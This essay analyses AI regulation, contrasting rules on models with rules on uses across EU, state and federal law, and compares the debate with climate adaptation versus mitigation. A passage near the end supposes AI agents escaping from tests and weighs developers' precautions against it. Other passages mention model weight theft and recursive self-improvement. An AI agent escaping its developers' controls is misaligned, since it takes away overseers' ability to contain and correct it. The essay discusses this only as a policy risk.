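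A rule on uses does nothing to prevent the theft of a model's weights, because the precautions have to be in place before anyone uses the stolen copy. The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to cover weight security in their published plans, and would have Congress's auditors report on whether current protections are enough. The FRONTIER Act would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Officials would then have some chance to warn likely targets before the thief used the model.

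## What happened when lawmakers tried to separate models from uses

The European Union first proposed regulating uses and later added duties for model developers. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as "high-risk", including screening job applicants, grading exams, deciding who can get credit and running water or power networks. Anyone selling a system for a high-risk use would have had to check its training data, make human oversight possible and document both before the sale. Sellers of most other software would have had few duties or none.

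### Why language models did not fit

The Commission's proposal classified a system by its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. This works for a program built to rank CVs, but a language model has no single intended purpose. Suppose a firm of 20 people had bought access to a language model and sold a CV-ranking tool based on it. The firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have had to show that the training data were suitable and check them for bias, even though it had never seen the data and could not retrain the model. The model's developer had the data and could retrain the model, but it would have had no duties because it had not built the model for hiring.

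In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's national governments suggested extending some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways. Almost any general-purpose system could be, so a developer might have had to assess one model for use in hiring, policing and water supply. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to create a separate set of duties instead for "foundation models", its name for large general-purpose models.

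Before they opposed SB 1047, OpenAI and Google had asked the EU to focus on applications. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people might use it in high-risk ways. Google had argued that the heaviest duties should go to companies that apply a model to a high-risk use.

### The French, German and Italian proposal

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the governments of France, Germany and Italy also argued, in a joint paper reported by Reuters, that the risks lay in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology itself. Their proposal would have required developers of foundation models to publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, and to follow codes of conduct. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and wanted no penalties at first.

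France hoped its startup Mistral would compete with the American laboratories, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. Critics attributed the proposal to lobbying by these companies. The worry that untested rules might hurt European developers most was reasonable, and a code is easier to revise than a statute. But the proposal would have done little for the firm with the CV-ranking tool. Because the code had no penalties, the firm would have depended on the developer's goodwill for information that the law required the firm to have.

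The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires all developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. Developers of models that the EU classes as posing a "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

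The duty to inform other companies makes the use rules workable, because a deployer cannot assess a hiring tool without knowing something about the model inside it. The testing duties address dangers, such as help with weapons, that can arise even if nobody puts the model to a high-risk use on the Commission's list.

The three governments got part of what they wanted, since developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties themselves are compulsory, and a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code appeared in July 2025. Of the companies that had opposed SB 1047, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Anthropic, which had cautiously supported SB 1047, also signed.

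### The EU's use rules fell behind its model rules

The high-risk rules were the original purpose of the AI Act, but most of them still do not apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, and companies said they could not prepare without the standards. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

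The model rules kept their original timetable. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The difference arises partly because a single office in Brussels can supervise the largest developers, while the high-risk rules need supervisors in 27 countries. The delay therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model rules make anyone safer, because by December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

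### What three American states require of developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, and all three are milder than SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

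Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require a developer to withhold a dangerous model, take reasonable care or hire an auditor. A company that publishes a poor plan and follows it can comply. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites xAI, which meets the law's requirements with a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford.

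The milder law divided SB 1047's opponents. Fei-Fei Li co-led the expert group that recommended this kind of transparency, and Newsom and Wiener drew on the group's report. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a federal testing agreement. Both companies spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it. a16z's head of government affairs said some of its provisions took startups into account, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop the technology. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

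New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it that December, and the amended law mostly follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules. It takes effect in January 2027.

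Ng wrote in his newsletter that the first version made unreasonable demands on model builders and would hinder open-source AI. A political fund financed by a16z and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. But OpenAI itself expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it, as did Anthropic, and both companies also asked for a federal law.

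Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) adds independent audits to similar reporting duties. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but frontier AI has few such standards and the act does not expressly let any agency write them. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving developers the least trouble, so the audits could become a formality. He thinks the act is well drafted, but that a state government cannot run a complex auditing programme for companies based elsewhere. The law had not taken effect when he wrote in July 2026.

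CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares the state bills and finds that the strongest failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. As a result, careful companies can comply cheaply, and the laws mostly hold developers to promises they wrote themselves.

### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado regulated uses of AI instead. In May 2024, three months before California's legislature passed SB 1047, Governor Jared Polis signed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school. It required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's effects, warn the people it affected and let them appeal. The law would not have covered a frontier model, however dangerous, that played no part in such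 decisions.

Polis had misgivings when he signed Colorado's law, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they delayed it until the end of June 2026. Technology trade groups, including TechNet, had lobbied for a delay. Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, but in April 2026 his company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

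In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The new version, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the mandatory impact assessments. A company must still tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in such a decision, explain a refusal, and give them a way to correct wrong information and ask for a human review.

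Colorado therefore passed its use rules before California passed SB 53, but will start applying them a year after California began applying SB 53. Colorado's experience shows that rules requiring precautions from every deployer can meet as much resistance as rules for developers, and from some of the same groups. It is not evidence against the approach a16z wanted, which was to punish employers who discriminate.

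### The moratorium that would have stopped both kinds of law

In May 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives tried to suspend most of these laws for ten years. They added a clause to a large budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" during that time. The clause exempted criminal laws and laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

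The budget bill covered "automated decision systems", so it affected far more than rules for model developers. It would have stopped Colorado's law and New York City's bias audits, along with any state law on frontier models. Bullock describes the plan as replacing every state law written specifically for AI with "essentially nothing". The bill contained no federal law on developers that could have replaced state rules on models.

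The House passed the bill 215 to 214. In the Senate, an attempt to shorten the ban to five years and exempt child safety laws failed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

a16z supported the moratorium, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were promoting it. Ng wrote that its defeat disappointed him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it. Its supporters could consistently say that laws against fraud and discrimination would have survived, since those apply to everyone. But they could not describe it as a way to regulate uses instead of models, because it would have blocked new state rules on both.

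President Trump revived the idea in November 2025, when he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and named Colorado's as an example of a bad one. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. Doing so, which lawyers call preemption, normally takes an act of Congress, and Jung argues that Congress will pass one only if both parties compromise.

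### The slogan as a boundary between Washington and the states

Obernolte and Trahan attempted that compromise in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft they released in June 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, a Democrat who had wanted stricter oversight, wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview had persuaded her to back a federal bill. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed, including how people use it.

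The draft turns "regulate uses, not models" into a rule about which government may do what. a16z had asked for much the same division in its roadmap for Congress, with development left to the federal government and harmful use to the states. But the draft would still regulate developers, replacing state duties with federal ones. The slogan's supporters had originally wanted no government to regulate how models are built, whereas the draft would apply that restriction only to the states.

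The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside assessors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, CAISI's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, and fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call.

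Bullock considers this the best federal framework proposed by then. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety plans, so a company could no longer comply with a vague one. It could also write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, filling a gap he sees in Illinois's law. He also points out that under the draft, CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an assessor or refusing access to records, but it is unclear what would happen if the assessor found the developer's precautions inadequate. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this.

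He still thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good because it would override too much state law. *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further, warning that the bill would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. On its face, the draft preserves most of these laws because they concern use. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports a more precise complaint, that states would lose power over the stage critics consider most important for safety.

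Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft's boundary matched a16z's request, but this was evidently not enough to win over the industry as a whole.

### Laws that fall on both sides of the boundary

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, changing the weights, and testing whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under this definition, it is easy to classify a rule on how to train a model or a rule on how a bank may use one. Many laws are harder to classify because they control what developers do before release in order to affect what happens afterwards.

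| California law | What it requires | Connection with development | Connection with use | Treatment, according to Trahan's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | Describes choices made during training | The developer must publish it when people can use the system | Preempted |
| SB 942 | Watermarks in AI-generated images, video and audio | The developer may have to build them in before release | They mark what users make | Partly preempted |
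| SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Plans cover testing before release | Incidents can happen after release | "Federalized" |

A developer can comply with AB 2013 by posting a web page, without changing its training data or how it trains the model. A defender of the law could therefore argue in court that it regulates the sale of a product, as a rule requiring a list of ingredients does. Trahan's office classifies the law as a rule on development, and objects that it covers startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That is a sensible reason for Congress to exempt small developers, but a company's size has no bearing on whether a law concerns models or uses.

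SB 942, the watermarking law, applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Whether it regulates models or uses could depend on how a company complies. One company might train its model to put a hidden mark in every picture, which changes the weights before deployment. Another might leave its model unchanged and add the mark with a separate program after the model produces the picture. The public gets the same protection either way. The law also requires companies to provide a free tool for checking whether a picture came from their system, which looks like a service provided after deployment. The draft would replace compulsory watermarks with voluntary federal standards.

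The word "federalized" in the last row may mislead because, according to Roll Call, the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Under the bill, California could no longer apply its own version of SB 53 and would help enforce Congress's version instead.

States could also avoid or violate the boundary depending on how they worded a law. Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from producing fake nude images of real people. It could ban companies from offering a product that makes them, which is a rule on deployment and would probably survive. It could instead require developers to train their models to refuse such requests, but that looks like a rule on development and would probably be void. A developer might respond to either law with the same retraining and tests.

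The draft also preserves product liability and other claims that come from court decisions rather than statutes. A state jury could still decide, after somebody was hurt, that a developer had been careless to release a model without testing it, but the state's legislature could not require the test beforehand. This would leave states with lawsuits, which are the weaker method for the largest harms because the developer may be unable to pay.

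It is also unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. If it does, states could pass rules aimed at an agent that a company runs in its own offices, but they could not if "deployment" means only giving a model to customers. Whether state rules could cover an incident like the Medicare breach would depend on that definition, although the harm to the victim would be the same either way.

Courts would have little guidance on what "specifically regulating" means because, as Bullock notes, no existing preemption law uses the phrase. Some commentators think it would affect only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock says he would welcome trading those three laws for a stronger federal one, but he doubts that a court would read the phrase so narrowly. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by listing the state duties it means to replace.

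### The Senate talks and their rivals

The House sponsors then introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It kept the audits and the transparency reports. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is numbered H.R. 9925 and its duties vary with the size of the developer. The sponsors again said they wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state ones.

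In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would in some ways have been stronger than SB 1047. It would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

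The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators disagreed over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. By mid-September the senators had not published any text, so companies that had fought SB 1047 had nothing definite to support or oppose.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz had said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the senators' own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

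Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, had offered a separate framework for frontier AI by early October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, the libertarian Cato Institute's response, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. Cato therefore objected more to a patchwork of rules than to any federal role. Cantwell's framework was still a proposal at the end of the year.

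### Anthropic's draft bill

*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had presented its own draft bill to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

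Anthropic's draft would have reversed the order of events in the Senate plan. Suppose a court needs three weeks to decide whether a company's model is too dangerous to release. Under the Senate plan, the government could have kept the model off the market while the company argued its case, whereas Anthropic's draft would have let the company release the model and keep it available during those weeks. The Senate plan would have cost the company three weeks of sales if the model was harmless. But if the model was dangerous and the company had published the weights, the court's decision under Anthropic's draft would have been useless.

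Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The draft had no legal force, but Anthropic had backed SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so even a supporter of state model rules was now prepared to see Congress replace some of them.

### The White House accord

The federal government acted fastest through voluntary measures. Shortly before the House draft appeared in June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, focused on their hacking abilities. On 29 September, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments courts cannot enforce as a statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name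 for AI in general.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against.

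Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which included compulsory audits. They have now accepted outside auditors, under an accord they can abandon without being fined. Its commitments cover how developers run their companies, not how anyone uses AI, even though the argument for regulating uses instead of models was supposed to keep developers' internal practices out of the debate.

### The new Congress

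The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking them to have a plan for AI ready on their first day. In the letter, he called for independent evaluation of AI systems and clear rules to hold companies accountable, suggested a select committee on AI, and asked senators to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Such a ban would be a clear example of a rule on development, because it would apply even if no customer ever used the result.

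Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Neither senator's letter was a bill. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

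Congress had enacted none of these proposals by 5 December 2026, so the state laws remained in force. Any bill, including H.R. 9925, will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A Democratic majority could then pass duties for developers while leaving state laws in place, but the bill would need either the signature of a president who has demanded a single federal standard or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

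## The comparison with adapting to climate change instead of cutting emissions

People have long argued over whether climate policy should act at the source of the danger or where it does harm. Mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause warming. Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that occurs, for example by building sea walls or planting crops that survive drought. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to both. But some people have stressed adaptation in a way that makes cutting emissions sound unnecessary or hopeless, and the argument for regulating AI uses instead of models can seem to treat model regulation the same way.

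Rex Tillerson, then head of the oil company ExxonMobil, gave a well-known example of adaptation-first rhetoric in June 2012. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but that humans had spent their "entire existence adapting" and would adapt to this too. He called it an engineering problem with engineering solutions. Tillerson did not reject every policy on emissions, and in 2009 he had said he preferred a carbon tax to tradable permits. Still, anyone who took the speech at face value would have seen little urgency in burning less fossil fuel.

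In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues compare cutting emissions to any measure that changes which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, since both tackle a risk at its source. Examples of such measures are training a model to refuse dangerous requests and selling access to a model instead of publishing its weights. They compare adapting to climate change to defending society against AI capabilities that have already spread.

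They cite an estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and they think AI policy gives adaptation too little weight when it comes to advanced systems. Most work on the risks of modest AI systems already concerns adaptation, they observe, while most work on advanced systems concerns the systems themselves. They want more defence against advanced AI in addition to restrictions, whereas people who use the slogan want defence instead of restrictions.

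The parallel is not exact, because some duties belong on both sides of it. A law that makes developers test their models and warn hospitals is a model rule, because it binds the developer. But the warning helps other people adapt to the danger without reducing it at the source.

### What defence does to the value of restraint

A simple model shows how the two kinds of policy affect each other. Suppose AI misuse would do 100 units of damage a year if nobody did anything about it. Let m be the share that developers' restraint removes at the source, and a the share of the remainder that society's defences stop. Then:

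damage = 100 × (1 − m) × (1 − a)

Good defences make restraint by developers less valuable, but still useful. With no defences, complete restraint cuts the damage from 100 units to 0. If defences already stop 60 percent of the damage, complete restraint prevents only the remaining 40 units.

Two policies are substitutes when more of one lowers the value of the other. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, explain that economists usually treat climate adaptation and mitigation as substitutes, because cheaper adaptation lowers the benefit of cutting another tonne of emissions.

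This gives opponents of model rules a real argument when the rules would sacrifice a lot. If complete restraint meant losing 50 units of software, medicines and research, it would be worthwhile without defences, when it prevents 100 units of damage. It would not be worthwhile with defences that reduce that benefit to 40 units. But if the unchecked damage were 1,000 units, complete restraint would still prevent 400 units behind the same defences, far more than the 50 lost.

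In the model, defences stop the same share of damage however large the threat becomes, which is optimistic. A sea wall built for a one-metre rise gives little protection against a three-metre rise. Gui and Dai note that without mitigation, warming can exceed society's capacity to adapt. Similarly, a hospital's security could stop most of today's attacks but few of next year's.

Defences also depend on knowing what to defend against. Bernardi and colleagues point out that learning about a capability early helps people work out how it might lead to harm and gives them more time to respond. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) makes a similar argument about the climate. Scientists could not predict regional changes well enough to say which adaptations people would need, or whether these would cost more than controlling emissions. The paper treats this uncertainty as a strong reason to both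 adapt and control emissions.

Suppose a law makes developers issue warnings and take precautions that remove a tenth of the damage at the source, so m is 0.1. Suppose also that a public defence programme stops 60 percent of the remaining damage with those warnings, but only 20 percent without them. The table compares this programme with one that works equally well in both cases.

| Policy | Damage if defence does not need warnings | Damage if defence needs warnings |
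|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Developer rules only | 90 | 90 |
| Defence only | 40 | 80 |
| Both | 36 | 36 |

The rules prevent 10 units of damage on their own. They prevent only 4 more when added to a defence programme that does not need warnings, but 44 more when added to one that does. In the second case, the two policies are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

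Nearly all of that benefit comes from the warnings. If the law required only warnings, m would be 0 and the damage with both policies would be 40, so the rules would still prevent 40 of the 44 units. The model therefore supports duties to test and report much more strongly than duties to refuse requests.

Defenders need developers' warnings more for some dangers than for others. In the PHP case, outside researchers found the flaws and alerted the maintainers, and no law on developers was involved. Defenders depend more on developers to warn them that a model can help with biological weapons, because outsiders cannot test the model before release unless the developer lets them, and after release its safeguards may hide what it can do.

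### Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions

Even if two policies work well together, talking about one might reduce political support for the other. Many environmentalists once had this worry about adaptation. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes an *Economist* article saying that environmentalists used to compare adaptation to putting out a fire on the Titanic, when the main thing was to change course. Gore, the former US vice-president, told the magazine he had once thought that adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention". He had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

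Roger Pielke Jr. had attacked this attitude in "Lifting the taboo on adaptation", a 2007 Nature commentary he wrote with Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz. One reason they gave was that any change in energy policy would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, and storms would keep coming in the meantime. They also argued that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as the growth of coastal towns. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they thought that building resilient societies would do more to secure a future on a warming planet than cutting emissions alone.

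Both reasons apply to AI. Rules on future models can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and criminals were shutting down hospitals with ransomware before language models could help them. Neglecting hospital security for fear of distracting legislators from SB 1047 would have been foolish. But the 2007 commentary criticized the neglect of adaptation, which doesn't make it a precedent for neglecting mitigation.

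Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether talk of adaptation distracts people from cutting emissions. Hearing about adaptation might make people relax, as some drivers may when they wear a seat belt. Researchers call this risk compensation. Or it might make the danger feel more real and so increase support for preventing it, which they call risk salience.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Some versions presented the technology as a way to save water or cut emissions, and another presented it as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read the others, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not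 reproduce this result. Neither experiment found evidence that reading about adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) surveyed 2,000 Americans to see whether information on the costs of adapting would change their support for raising the gasoline tax. Respondents read different versions of a short article about the tax increase. The researchers later described the work in an article for The Conversation titled with their advice to environmentalists, *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*.

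*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) is a more recent test that used a real policy and real behaviour. It surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers in early 2023, of whom 369 gave complete answers. Some watched an animated video that presented cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched a version about cutting emissions, and a control group saw no video. The adaptation video significantly increased support for a national agreement to cut farming emissions, while the mitigation video had no significant effect. Neither video made any difference to whether farmers applied for the government's cover-crop subsidy that autumn.

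Byfuglien and colleagues also summarise five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran in four countries. In two of them, people who first concentrated on adaptation became more favourable to mitigation. The evidence as a whole suggests that thinking about adaptation either leaves public support for mitigation unchanged or slightly raises it, which is reassuring for those who fear that adaptation distracts from cutting emissions.

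These experiments are less reassuring about legislation, because they measured what ordinary people thought shortly after reading an article or watching a video, not what happens when a trade association offers a busy committee a bill on deepfakes as a substitute for one on frontier models. A legislature has limited time and money, and a vivid account of the danger will not win over a lobbyist who wants to avoid regulation. One anecdote from AI does fit the idea of risk salience. Trahan came to back a federal law on developers because of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced together with help for defenders.

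### Where AI differs from the climate

Short delays are much more useful in AI policy than in climate policy. Much of the carbon dioxide a power station emits stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so postponing a tonne of emissions by six months does almost nothing to reduce the damage. Postponing a model's release by six months can achieve a lot if software companies and hospitals use the time to repair their systems.

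Emissions are also easy to measure. A government can estimate a country's carbon dioxide fairly accurately from the fuel it burns, and a tonne has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so the government can tax every tonne without asking what the fuel was for. AI danger has no such unit. Training compute is the closest thing to one, but it has become a worse guide as developers find other ways to improve their models. Bernardi and colleagues write that AI's role in causing harm is often "indirect, diffuse and unpredictable", far more so than with the climate or smoking. This makes an AI equivalent of a carbon tax hard to design. It also makes adaptation harder, since defenders may not know where the next harm will come from or whether AI contributed to the last one.

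The evidence on warming is far more settled than the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties. Scientists have long temperature records and several independent ways of tracing the warming to human emissions. The evidence on AI consists of capability tests, small trials, near misses and arguments about models that do not exist yet. Supporters of model rules should therefore not treat someone who doubts that a chatbot would be much use to a terrorist like someone who denies that the planet is warming. But AI evidence goes out of date much faster. A sceptic who relied on what models could do in 2024 would have missed the jump in exploit writing that Epoch AI measured in 2026.

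Another difference favours the slogan's supporters, because AI can help repair the damage it makes possible, so restricting it can weaken defence. In the numerical example above, suppose society's defences stop 60 percent of the damage and developers then withhold a powerful model from everyone. This removes 30 percent of the damage at the source, but defenders also lose the model and stop only 40 percent of the rest, so total damage rises from 40 units to 42. If vetted defenders keep their access and still stop 60 percent, total damage falls to 28. This is an argument against blanket restrictions, such as the export controls that left defenders without Mythos 5 for part of June, but not against selective access, which a developer has to organise.

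Relying on AI for defence may also increase the danger. Gui and Dai use a mathematical model to study this problem in climate policy, where AI helps society adapt to warming but needs a great deal of electricity. Under some conditions, worse climate damage makes advanced AI more valuable, so developers keep building it, partly with fossil power, and emissions continue. Gui and Dai call this an "adaptation trap". Cybersecurity could have a similar trap. As attacks get worse, defenders will pay more for the strongest models, and that money will help build the next generation, which attackers will eventually get too.

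The last difference is that each country that cuts emissions reduces the total, while a single developer can spread a capability even if all the others show restraint. If nine of ten countries with equal emissions stopped emitting, total emissions would fall by 90 percent. But if ten developers could each build a model able to run a cyberattack, and one of them published its model's weights, every attacker could have the capability. The other nine would only have delayed this by keeping their models private.

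This limits the comparison for misuse by outsiders, but it matters less for accidents inside a company. If ten developers are equally likely to let an agent escape from a test, and nine of them take effective precautions, the expected number of escapes falls by about 90 percent even if the tenth takes none. Developers' precautions against such accidents therefore add up, much as cuts in emissions do.

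### Arguments for delay and their AI counterparts

Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, list 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. They began with their own knowledge as social scientists and refined the list using news coverage and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They sort the arguments into four groups: redirecting responsibility, offering solutions that change too little, emphasising the downsides of climate policy, and surrendering to climate change. Several of the arguments have close counterparts in the debate over AI.

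| Climate argument | Nearest AI argument | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism: consumers should change their habits | Users should answer for harm, not developers | Good |
| The free-rider excuse: other countries will profit if we act | China will win the race if the United States regulates | Good |
| No sticks, just carrots: policy should be voluntary | Developers should sign commitments that carry no penalties | Good |
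| Technological optimism: inventions will solve the problem | AI will defend us against AI | Partial, because some AI defences already work |
| Appeal to well-being: giving up fossil fuels would ruin lives | Liability for makers would cost the public its blenders and dialysis machines | Partial, because strict liability could have this effect |
| Policy perfectionism: ambitious policy would lose public support | Lawmakers should wait for exact thresholds and agreed standards | Poor |
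| Doomism: it is too late to prevent catastrophe | Dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the law does | Poor |

The two arguments are most alike in how they assign responsibility. *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) quotes Yale University's explanation for keeping its investments in fossil fuels. Yale held that "consumption of fossil fuels, not production" was the root of the problem, and that targeting suppliers while ignoring the damage caused by consumers was misdirected. Perault makes nearly the same argument about the hammer.

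The AI version of the argument is stronger in one respect, because a fraudster who uses a model has chosen to commit a crime and deserves the blame for it, whereas a motorist causes emissions by using petrol exactly as the oil company intended, along with a billion other people. It is weaker in another, because no oil company can sell petrol that burns without emitting carbon dioxide, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse some harmful requests.

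Lamb and colleagues use "policy perfectionism" to mean excessive caution for fear of losing public support. Their example is a German minister who defended a low carbon price by citing his responsibility for "social peace". Despite its name, the term doesn't cover the complaint that SB 1047's threshold was a poor measure of danger. Critics of SB 1047 mostly objected to the policy itself, saying that it would not work or would do harm, and some of these objections were right.

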